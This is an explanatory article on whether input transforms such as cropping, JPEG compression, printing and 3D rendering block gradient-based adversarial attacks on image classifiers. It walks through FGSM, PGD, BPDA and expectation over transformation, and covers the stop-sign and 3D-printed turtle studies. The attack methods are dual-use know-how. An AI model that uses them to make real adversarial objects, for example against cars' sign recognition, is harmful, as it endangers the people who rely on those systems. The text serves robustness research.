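# Do Input Transforms Such as 3D Rendering Stop Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers?

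## How gradient attacks work and what a transform changes

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the original class. The strongest methods for finding such changes use gradients, which measure how much the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Most pictures go through other steps, called input transforms, before they reach the network. For example, a camera captures a scene, a program compresses or resizes a file, or a defender adds random noise. Researchers have argued since the mid-2010s over whether an input transform can stop a gradient-based attack.

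Suppose an attacker controls the texture of a 3D turtle model, the colour pattern wrapped around its shape. The network receives only a rendering, a flat picture of the turtle from some camera position, and the attacker cannot edit that picture's pixels directly. Can the attacker still calculate how to recolour the turtle so that the network misclassifies it?

### From the loss to an attack

A gradient attack starts from the loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, use the standard loss, cross-entropy: L = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y for the image x. Training a network means using back-propagation to calculate how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss. An attacker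 keeps the weights fixed and uses back-propagation to calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one number per pixel value.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack changes every pixel value by the same amount ε, raising it where the gradient of the loss is positive and lowering it where the gradient is negative. For logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, no other change of that size increases the loss more. Suppose a classifier with four pixels has weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and a constant term of −0.6, and every pixel is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0.4, which the curve converts to a probability of 0.60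 for the correct label. The gradient of the loss is (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20, 0.80). With ε = 0.1, the attacker changes the image to (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6). The score drops to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, so the classifier switches to the other label.

The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this fact. A colour image 299 pixels square contains 268,203 numbers. If each had a weight of size 0.01, changing every number in the direction that lowers the score by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, would shift the score by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting it by about 0.02. The attack's effect in this example comes almost entirely from knowing whether to raise or lower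 each number, so a defence that only hides the direction can look very strong.

In a neural network the gradient changes as the image moves, and a single step soon goes stale. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π brings back any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε or falls outside the valid range. The attack increases the loss, but it is called gradient descent because this is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. Kurakin and colleagues, who called their version the basic iterative method, moved each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step; for ε = 8 levels, their rule gives ten steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) added random starting points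 within the allowed range because the loss has many separate peaks there. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much higher peaks than PGD finds. The conjecture depends on the gradient being a reliable guide to how the loss changes, and a transform may make it less reliable.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attacker with no limits could swap in a picture of something else, so researchers set a perturbation budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write it as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, and ε is the limit. The usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common budget is 8 brightness levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean distance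 over all the pixel values. Neither follows human vision closely. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that sliding a picture one pixel sideways can produce a huge ℓ2 distance, even though nobody would notice the shift.

The attacker's goal matters as much as the budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the standard definitions. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose beforehand. In a targeted attack, the attacker changes the image to reduce the loss for the chosen label, instead of increasing the loss for the correct one. An untargeted success can mean little on ImageNet, a photo collection whose labels include many dog breeds, because the attack may only change the label from one sled dog to another.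 Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a defence that stops them may still fail against untargeted ones.

Robust accuracy measures how well a defence withstands attacks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, define it as the probability that an image keeps its correct label under every change within the budget. Researchers can't try every change, so they run particular attacks and report the accuracy that remains. That figure can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Some papers also count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which makes percentages hard to compare across papers.

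How strong an attack can be depends on what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a white-box attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights and how the defence works, including the probability of each random draw it makes at test time, but not the draws themselves. A black-box attacker has no access to the network's internals and must either query the system or train a substitute network and attack that. Queries can be used to estimate gradients, but many are needed. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that estimating one gradient for a 200-by-200-pixel colour image, by slightly changing one value at a time, takes 120,001 queries. Some papers use the term gray-box for an intermediate setting, in which the attacker knows the network but not the transform in front of it.

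Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the most knowledgeable attacker. They follow a principle cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century, which is to treat the method as public and keep secret only a small piece that is easy to replace and impossible to extract. By that standard, a defense can treat its fresh random draws as secret, but not the list of transforms it draws from.

An adaptive attack is designed against a specific defence, and a test without one is weak evidence that the defence works. *MissClick* (2026), a study of attacks on models that locate buttons on a computer screen, applies JPEG compression and blurring to adversarial images optimised without either. The attacks succeed far less often, but the paper states that this does not establish robustness against an attacker who optimises through the preprocessing.

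### Putting a transform in front of the network

Write x for whatever the attacker controls, t for the transform and f for the network. The whole system computes f(t(x)). The network's own input is u = t(x), and a white-box attacker can compute the gradient there, ∇ᵤL, exactly as before. The attacker needs the gradient with respect to x, and the chain rule supplies it:

∇ₓL = Jₜ(x)ᵀ ∇ᵤL

Jₜ is the Jacobian of the transform, a table with one row for each number in u and one column for each number in x. Each entry is how fast that output number changes as that input number changes. The superscript ᵀ means that the attacker reads the table in reverse, from the picture back to the thing in it.

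Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues observe in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that with a fixed pose and fixed lighting, a basic renderer computes every pixel as a weighted mix of texture colours plus a constant, so t(x) = Mx + b and the Jacobian is M. Suppose the turtle's texture has three patches, A, B and C, and the rendering has two pixels. The first pixel mixes 70% of A with 30% of B, the second shows only B, and C lies on the far side of the shell. Suppose also that the gradient at the network's input is 0.5 for the first pixel and −0.2 for the second. The texture gradient is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for A, 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.05 for B, and zero for C, so the attacker should brighten A and darken B.

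A gradient attack can therefore work on the turtle, at least from one camera position. Patch C has no effect on this view but may have the largest effect on the next, so an attacker who wants the turtle to fool the network from all sides has to combine gradients from many views. The attacker changes the texture, but a person sees the rendered object, so Athalye and colleagues apply the budget to the distance between renderings, averaged over views, rather than the distance between textures.

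Some renderers don't provide their Jacobian, but attackers can work around this. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attack robot-control models inside a simulator that provides no gradient for object colours. They render the target object again in a differentiable renderer, a program that also computes how each pixel changes with the texture. They match camera, pose and lighting between the two programs, compute the gradient in the differentiable one, and copy the resulting texture back to the simulator.

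### Four things a transform can do

A transform may pass the gradient through, shrink the perturbation, have no useful derivative, or change at random on each use. Many transforms do more than one of these. Only shrinking the perturbation removes adversarial inputs; the other effects may leave them all there and change only how hard they are to find.

Gradients pass through rendering, cropping, rotation and smooth resizing, so an attacker can treat such a transform as one more layer of the network and run PGD on the combined system. The only change is a longer chain of derivatives.

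Shrinking is easiest to see in the four-pixel classifier. Suppose a transform replaces the first two pixels by their average, and the last two by theirs, before the classifier sees the image. The clean image is uniform, so its score stays at 0.4. But the attacker's changes within each pair now partly cancel, and the combined weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whose absolute values sum to 2 instead of 8. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can lower the score only to 0.2, so no adversarial example exists within that limit. The attacker now needs ε above 0.2, up from 0.05. However, the transform also discards the differences within each pair, which the classifier may rely on for other images.

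A transform can also help the attacker. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes pictures altered so slightly that they look unchanged at full size but become a different picture when the system scales them down.

Rounding is the standard example of a transform with no useful derivative. Suppose the system rounds each of the four pixels to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A tiny change to a pixel at 0.5 disappears after rounding, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. With ε = 0.1, no attack can succeed, because every allowed change rounds back to 0.5. With ε = 0.13, the attacker can move the pixels far enough to round to a neighbouring level, which enlarges each change to 0.25 and lowers the score from 0.4 to −1.6. The gradient is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists.

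Whether rounding protects a classifier depends on where the pixel values lie. In MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits, almost every pixel is close to black or white, so an attacker limited to modest changes cannot push it across the midpoint. Chen and colleagues proved in 2018 that rounding protects when pixel values form well-separated clusters like these. Pixel values in colour photographs are spread across the whole range, so many lie near a rounding boundary. Using fewer, wider levels would leave fewer pixels near a boundary but would also erase detail that the classifier needs. For photographs, rounding mostly hides the gradient, and an attacker can often get a workable one by computing it as if the rounding step did nothing. This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real transform forwards and a differentiable stand-in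 backwards.

When a transform is random, the attacker computes a gradient for one draw, but the system classifies the image with another. If the system shifts each picture sideways by a random distance, for example, a perturbation tuned to a shift of three pixels may do nothing at a shift of ten, and PGD with a single draw per step follows a noisy direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduces this noise by averaging the gradients over many draws, which works because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss. The system may also misclassify the same image on some draws and not on others, so an evaluation has to specify how often it must fail for an attack to count as successful. The randomness offers no protection if one small change fools the network on nearly every draw. If no allowed change fools it on most draws, the protection is real, but it comes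 from the transform reducing the set of changes that work, not from noise in the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues (2018) call gradients "obfuscated" when a defence has made them missing, random or numerically useless. The last case includes very long chains of computation, in which the product of many Jacobians shrinks towards zero or grows very large.

### Transforms from the world and transforms from a defender

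The same mathematics covers two different situations. In one, the physical world imposes the transform. An attacker who prints a picture or paints an object has no direct control over the pixels that reach the network, because the printer alters the colours and the viewer chooses the distance and angle. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish this attacker, who must go through a camera, from one who can feed a file to the classifier. Nobody designed these distortions to resist attack, but nobody can write down their exact Jacobian either, so the attacker has to simulate or approximate them. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) approximates them. It prints and photographs real images, feeds the photographs to the network, and computes the gradient as if printing and photographing had left the picture unchanged.

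In the other situation, a defender adds the transform on purpose, typically in software, and the attacker usually submits a digital file and controls every pixel. The defender can choose the transform, tune its strength and retrain the network to handle it, but loses some accuracy on ordinary images. A white-box attacker can run the same code. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), an early paper in favour of such defences, argues that a transform's effectiveness in practice depends on whether an adversary can build it into the attack. It recommends transforms that are both non-differentiable and random, although neither property by itself makes the perturbation smaller.

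## 2015 to mid-2017: changes of view seem to destroy adversarial examples

Image classifiers learn from photographs in which objects appear at many sizes and positions, so they usually recognise a dog whether it fills the frame or stands in a corner. This training does not teach them to respond consistently to an adversarial perturbation that has moved or changed size. Between 2015 and mid-2017, several research groups therefore argued that an ordinary change of view could spoil an attack while leaving the object recognisable.

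The four-pixel classifier described earlier shows how this can happen. Its weights are (2, −1, 3, −2), and with ε = 0.1 the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two, which lowers the score from 0.4 to −0.4. If the image is then shifted one pixel to the right, with the last pixel moving to the front, each of the attacker's changes falls on a weight of the opposite sign. The clean image is uniform, so the shift doesn't affect it. The score rises to 1.2, and the classifier is more confident in the correct label than it was before the attack.

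### Cropping to the object

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, proposed running the network on a selected region of the image, resized to fit the network's input, and discarding the rest. They argued that a network responds almost linearly to small changes on an object it recognises. The score after a crop t then splits into two parts:

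f(t(x + δ)) ≈ w·t(x) + w·t(δ)

Here δ is the perturbation and w holds the weights of the linear classifier that the network resembles near x. Training on objects of all sizes keeps w·t(x) high after the crop. Luo and colleagues hypothesised that w·t(δ) shrinks, because training does not have this effect on perturbations, which look nothing like the objects in the training photographs.

They tested this on three ImageNet networks, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. One of them, AlexNet, scored 78.4% on clean images, 0.5% under attack, and 78.0% after they cropped the attacked images to the object. Those crops used hand-drawn boxes, which a working system would not have. Crops chosen by a program that predicts where people look still restored AlexNet's accuracy to 70.8%.

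The recovery looks so complete partly because the attack searched for the smallest perturbation that caused an error. Such a perturbation leaves the image barely across the decision boundary, so weakening it slightly can restore the correct classification. In tests that instead fixed the perturbation's size near the limit of visibility, cropping recovered 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy.

Luo and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the crop. A perturbation computed on the cropped object cut AlexNet's accuracy from 81.9% to 1.8%, so cropping alone did not stop the attack. Shifting the crop slightly restored accuracy to 76.8%, and they concluded that a defender could keep choosing crops the attacker had not planned for. They did not test a perturbation designed to work across many crops at once.

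### Compression and scanning

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) started from the fact that ImageNet consists of JPEG files. A perturbed image is very unlikely to be one that JPEG compression could have produced, so compressing it again might move it back towards the kind of image the network was trained on. The fast gradient sign method, limited to changes of one brightness level out of 255, cut the accuracy of the OverFeat network from 58% to 23%, and compression raised it to 48%. When the limit was ten levels, compression raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%.

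Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any noise of the same size would work as well as compression. They took the changes that compression made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image, and accuracy fell to 7%. The benefit therefore came from the particular changes JPEG makes, though they could not explain why. They called compression far from a solution, since even their largest perturbations were barely visible. The following year, *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless proposed it as a defence.

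The most confident early claim concerned distortions that printing and scanning introduce without any deliberate defense. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) printed and scanned an image to see what distortions appeared, then simulated them on MNIST digits with a one-pixel shift, noise, blur, and a crop. They started with 10,000 fast gradient sign examples that all fooled the network. After the combined distortions, the network classified 79.7% of them correctly. Converting the attacked digits to pure black and white, a common step in reading documents, brought the figure to 99.2%. They concluded that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

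This attack also stopped at the smallest ε that produced an error, and MNIST is unusually well suited to rounding. Graese and colleagues made an exception for attackers who submit a file directly, for example to get past an image filter.

They extended the argument to traffic signs. They assumed that a car's camera takes 30 frames of an adversarial sign and that the classifier gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. They put the chance of 15 wrong frames at about one in a million, though their formula gives about one in six million. The independence assumption is weak because successive frames show the same sign from nearly the same place. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, and an attacker can try to make it work in all of them.

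### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues put real paper and a real camera between the attack and the network. To measure the effect they defined the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after a transform:

d = Σ c(xₖ) · [1 − c(x′ₖ)] · c(t(x′ₖ)) / Σ c(xₖ) · [1 − c(x′ₖ)]

Here xₖ is a clean image, x′ₖ is its adversarial version, and c equals 1 if the classifier gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the images that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong when attacked. The numerator counts how many of these it gets right again after the transform t. A rate of 100% means that the transform undid every successful attack.

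Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone, and classified the photos with Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. When the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, photographing destroyed 12.5% of the examples from the one-step fast method, 40.4% of those from the basic iterative method, and 72.2% of those from an iterative attack that aimed for the label the network considered least likely. Smaller limits mostly made the examples more fragile. At 4 levels, photographing destroyed 90.3% of the least-likely-label examples.

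The most effective attack on digital files was therefore the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods find subtle patterns that depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. Consistent with this explanation, when they selected only images on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate for the basic iterative method at 16 levels rose from 40.4% to 60.0%.

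Both believers and sceptics could cite these results. The camera pointed roughly straight at the page, and software then warped each picture back into a square of the original size, which removed most of the variation in distance and angle that would occur with a camera in the street. But the attacks made no allowance for printing or photography, so Kurakin and colleagues described their success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who modelled the camera could achieve.

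### Stop signs seen from a car

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois addressed the missing variation in distance and angle in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They argued that a self-driving car sees a sign many times as it approaches, and that a perturbation that works from one spot will fail from most others. They tested this with YOLO, an object detector that finds the objects in a scene and draws a labelled box around each.

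They photographed 180 stop signs from a car window and altered 100 of the images to fool YOLO. They made the other 30 images in the experiment to fool a traffic-sign classifier, which they had trained on German signs and 150 of their own photographs. They used the fast sign method with a very large pixel change of 51 brightness levels, an iterative version of it, and L-BFGS, an optimiser that searches for a small change that fools the network. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres. They then ran YOLO on all the photographs, including those of signs made to fool the classifier.

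| Network attacked | Attack | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | None | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| YOLO | Fast sign | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | None | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Classifier | Fast sign | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
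| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The paper's clearest evidence came from the iterative attack on YOLO, whose destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. Relative detection, the detection rate for attacked signs divided by the rate for clean signs at the same distance, rose from 45% to 96%, so at 1.5 metres YOLO found the attacked signs almost as often as the clean ones.

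For a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues fixed large printed signs to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the adversarial signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. The researchers concluded that existing attacks work only in carefully chosen situations, and that a simple majority vote over frames should protect a car. In the paper's text, which is more cautious than its title, they wrote that "we might not need to worry" in many real circumstances. They left open whether it is possible to construct examples that are adversarial from many or most viewpoints. If it isn't, they suggested, adversarial examples may turn out to be a curiosity with little practical impact.

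### Attacks optimised for one view

The table supports a narrower conclusion than the title. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs made for the detector test, so an attack had few detections to prevent. The published destruction rates are also consistent with counting only signs whose clean version YOLO had detected at the same distance, in which case the 86% is 24 signs out of 28. At 0.5 metres, where YOLO worked better, the iterative attack cut detection from 65% to 29%. If frames from a moving car behaved like those photographs, a majority vote among the close frames would usually miss the sign.

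Distance did not always weaken the attack either. The fast sign examples made against the classifier worked better from further away, with a destruction rate of 70% at 0.5 metres and 22% at 1.5 metres. The 22% probably represents 2 signs out of 9, so it is weak evidence. Still, Lu and colleagues had a plausible explanation, that these perturbations were coarser and so easier for the camera to pick up from a distance. They accepted that a perturbation may work best at a particular distance. That leaves open whether an attacker could choose that distance or widen the range around it.

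They also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was not ideal. It pushed all of the detector's outputs towards zero, including box positions, instead of concentrating on the confidence score for stop signs.

All the experiments from Luo and colleagues to Lu and colleagues share a larger problem. The researchers optimised each perturbation for a single fixed view, then tested whether it also worked in others. The results are good evidence that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, but very weak evidence about whether robust ones exist, because the researchers had not looked for any.

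In the four-pixel classifier example, the perturbation that fails after a one-pixel slide is the best one for the original position. An attacker who expects the image to slide can darken all four pixels equally. The weights add up to 2, so darkening each pixel by 0.21 lowers the score from 0.4 to −0.02, wherever the image has slid to. The attacker now needs a budget just over 0.2, compared with just over 0.05 for a fixed position. The change of view helps the defender by forcing the attacker to use a larger perturbation, but it doesn't make the attack impossible.

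Researchers had reason to suspect well before 2017 that attackers could get around such transforms. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, to clean up attacked images of digits. It removed at least 90% of the errors. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, the attack needed even smaller changes than attacking the classifier alone. For their convolutional network, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They warned that an attacker can always backpropagate through pre-processing.

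In October 2016, *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, also described a physical attack that allowed for some movement, using printed eyeglass frames to fool face-recognition networks. The researchers optimised the frames' colours over a set of photographs of the wearer, moving the frames by up to three pixels and rotating them by up to four degrees at every step. Three wearers avoided recognition in at least 80% of their photographs, although one needed larger frames. The wearers stood at a fixed distance and changed pose only slightly, so the experiment did not show whether such an attack would work on a road. Lu and colleagues cited this work but did not test an attack that allowed for movement in the same way.

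Nicolas Papernot, who had worked on adversarial examples with Goodfellow, soon told Quartz that a more sophisticated attacker would probably craft a pattern to work at different angles. David Forsyth, who co-wrote the Illinois paper, said the correct conclusion was that more research was needed. Within days, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) confirmed that a zoom of just 1.002 could undo an ordinary adversarial image, but also presented adversarial images optimised over many views that survived. By December, three of the Illinois researchers had made a physical stop sign that could fool a detector, though the changes to it had to be large and obvious (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

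## 2017 to 2018: optimising through the renderer, and the 3D-printed turtle

When the Illinois group published its stop-sign experiments in July 2017, it left open whether anyone could make an example that stays adversarial from most viewpoints. On 17 July Athalye posted a picture of a cat that Inception v3 labelled a desktop computer at every scale he had aimed for, although he had altered only the cat's pixels. He treated the change of scale as part of the classifier. He attacked a large collection of networks, each of which resized the picture by a random amount before classifying it, and searched for a single picture that would fool the collection. When he added random rotations, shifts, noise and brightness changes, the same search produced a picture that stayed adversarial under those too.

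Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) noted in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the first cat image, made to withstand changes of scale, had slightly blurred fur that most people would miss, while the second, made to withstand changes of scale and orientation, had obvious artefacts. By the end of October, Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok had published a general version of the method, expectation over transformation (EOT), and applied it to solid objects.

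### Averaging over views

An ordinary targeted attack looks for the image x′, within the budget, that maximises log P(y* | x′), where y* is the label the attacker wants. Athalye and colleagues maximise an average instead, taken over transforms t from a distribution T that the attacker chooses:

maximise 𝔼ₜ[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ], subject to 𝔼ₜ[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

In the cat example, t rotates or resizes the picture. For a 3D object, x is the texture and t renders the object in a random pose.

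The logarithm heavily penalises textures that fail in even a few difficult views. With 40 views, a texture that gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in 39 of them and 0.001 in the last has an average log-probability of −0.18. A texture that gives the label a probability of only 0.85 in every view scores higher, at −0.16, so the optimisation favours it.

In practice the four researchers dropped the hard limit on distance and subtracted a penalty:

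maximise 𝔼ₜ[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

LAB records colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Equal distances in LAB look roughly equally different to a person, which is not true of red, green and blue values. The number λ sets how much visible change the attacker will accept for a gain in confidence. A penalty is much easier to handle than a limit because the attacker only has to clip colours to the valid range, rather than work out which textures look close enough on average. But the penalty doesn't keep the change below a fixed size, so EOT success rates are hard to compare with those of a PGD attack limited to changes of 8 brightness levels.

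To climb this objective the attacker needs its gradient. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ 𝔼ₜ[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] = 𝔼ₜ[ ∇ log P(y* | t(x′)) ]

This holds because the attacker fixes T in advance, so altering x′ does not alter which transforms are likely. The exact average would cover every possible view, usually infinitely many, so the attack estimates it from a sample:

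1. Draw a batch of random transforms from T.
2. Apply each one to the current x′ and run the network on the results.
3. Back-propagate through the network and then through each transform, which gives one gradient per view.
4. Average these gradients with the penalty included, take a small step and clip.
5. Draw new transforms and repeat.

Drawing new views at each step matters because the errors in the estimated gradient then tend to cancel over the run. If the attacker used the same forty views throughout, the search could settle on a texture that works in those forty but fails at views in between.

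In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye uses a standard attack with 100 steps and a budget of 2 brightness levels to make a classifier label a picture of a cat "guacamole", but the label is lost when the picture is rotated by 22.5°. A second attack samples ten rotations between −45° and 45° at every step and runs for 300 steps with a budget of 8 levels, and its guacamole label persists when the picture is rotated. He did not look for the smallest budget that would work in either case, so the fourfold increase is only a rough indication of how much more budget the extra robustness requires.

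### Why a renderer does not block the gradient

An attacker who controls only the texture needs only the renderer's derivative with respect to the texture. This avoids differentiating the calculations of perspective, hidden surfaces and lighting that make a 3D renderer seem harder to differentiate than a rotation. Once the pose, camera and lighting are fixed, a simple renderer reduces to the formula t(x) = Mx + b from the first section, where M holds the mixing weights and b the background.

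To colour a pixel, a renderer must find the coordinates where that pixel falls on the texture, and those coordinates provide most of what is needed to build M. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to return them, built M from them, and differentiated Mx + b without changing the rest of the renderer's code. Each pixel depends on only a small patch of texture, so M consists mostly of zeros and multiplying by it takes little computation. M changes in a complicated way when the object turns, but the attacker doesn't have to differentiate that change because the program recomputes M and b for each new pose. Attacks that alter the object's shape, the lighting or the camera position also need derivatives with respect to those properties.

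The calculation is easy to do by hand for a texture with three cells and a rendering with two pixels. The pixel gradient is the gradient of the target label's log-probability with respect to each pixel's brightness, so a positive value means brightening that pixel helps the attacker.

In pose A, the first pixel mixes half of cell 1 with half of cell 2, and the second mixes a quarter of cell 2 with three quarters of cell 3. The rows of M are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0.75). If the pixel gradient is (2, −1), the texture gradient is:

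(0.5 × 2, 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1, −0.75 × 1) = (1, 0.75, −0.75)

In pose B, cell 1 is out of sight. The first pixel shows only cell 2, and the second mixes cells 2 and 3 equally, so the rows are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). With a pixel gradient of (−1, 3), the texture gradient is:

(0, −1 + 0.5 × 3, 0.5 × 3) = (0, 0.5, 1.5)

The average over the two poses is (0.5, 0.625, 0.375). An attacker using this average would brighten cell 3, whereas using pose A alone would lead them to darken it.

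Suppose an attacker changes each cell by 0.1. Following the gradient for pose A means brightening cells 1 and 2 and darkening cell 3, which, to a first approximation, raises the target's log-probability by 0.25 in pose A but lowers it by 0.10 in pose B. Following the average gradient means brightening all three cells, which raises it by about 0.10 in pose A and 0.20 in pose B. The texture now works better in both views, but the gain in pose A is less than half what it was for a change of the same size. Rendering therefore leaves the gradient intact, and any protection it gives comes from disagreement between views, which an attacker can often overcome with a larger change.

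### Images, textures and two printed objects

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception v3, which classifies 78.0% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. They chose every target label at random. For flat images, they made one adversarial version of each of the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and classified it under 1,000 random transforms. For simulated objects, they used ten 3D models: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. They made 20 adversarial textures for each model, one per target label, and rendered each of the 200 textured models in 100 random poses.

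Computing a new pose is slow, so for the 3D objects they averaged over batches of 40 views and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step, leaving at least 8 new views each time. They then 3D-printed two objects in colour, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each.

| Test | Correct before the attack | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct after the attack |
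|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 70.0% | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated objects | 68.8% | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100% | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100% | 59% | 31% | 10% |

How often the classifier chose the attacker's target label is better evidence that the attack worked than how often it was wrong. Inception v3 mislabelled about 30% of the random views of untouched images and simulated objects, but it gave them the target label in only about 0.01% of views.

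Results were also less consistent for 3D objects than for flat images. In the October 2017 version of the paper, the least successful of the 1,000 flat images received its target label in 80.1% of views. The 3D test in that version used five models and 100 textures, and individual results ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 84.0%. So the method usually works very well on a simulated object but occasionally fails completely. In the final version, the researchers tried four values of λ for each pairing of object and target, aiming for more than 90% on held-out views. The average was 83.4%, so some pairings fell short of that goal.

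LabSix's own announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), describes the turtle as classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint". The paper reports that the network labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in only two. After "rifle", the most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". Many of the baseball photographs that were not labelled "espresso" were labelled "coffee" or "bakery". A majority vote over frames, which Lu and colleagues had suggested in July would protect a car, would have returned "rifle" for the turtle photographs and "espresso" for the baseball ones.

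The researchers took the 100 photographs while walking around each object and moving it up and down, and they acknowledge that they did not draw the viewpoints from a defined distribution. More importantly, they printed only two adversarial objects, which gave quite different results. Two are enough to prove that such objects exist, which the Illinois group had doubted for road signs, but too few to estimate reliably how often an attacker would succeed with a new one.

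### Why an approximate model of the world was enough

In simulation the attacker knows the distribution of views exactly, because the same program generates the training and test poses. A photograph of a printed turtle depends on the printer, the lamp, the lens and the sensor, and Athalye and colleagues had no exact model of any of them. They used broad random ranges instead:

| | Flat images | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
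|---|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | Any | Any |
| Shift | Anywhere in the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
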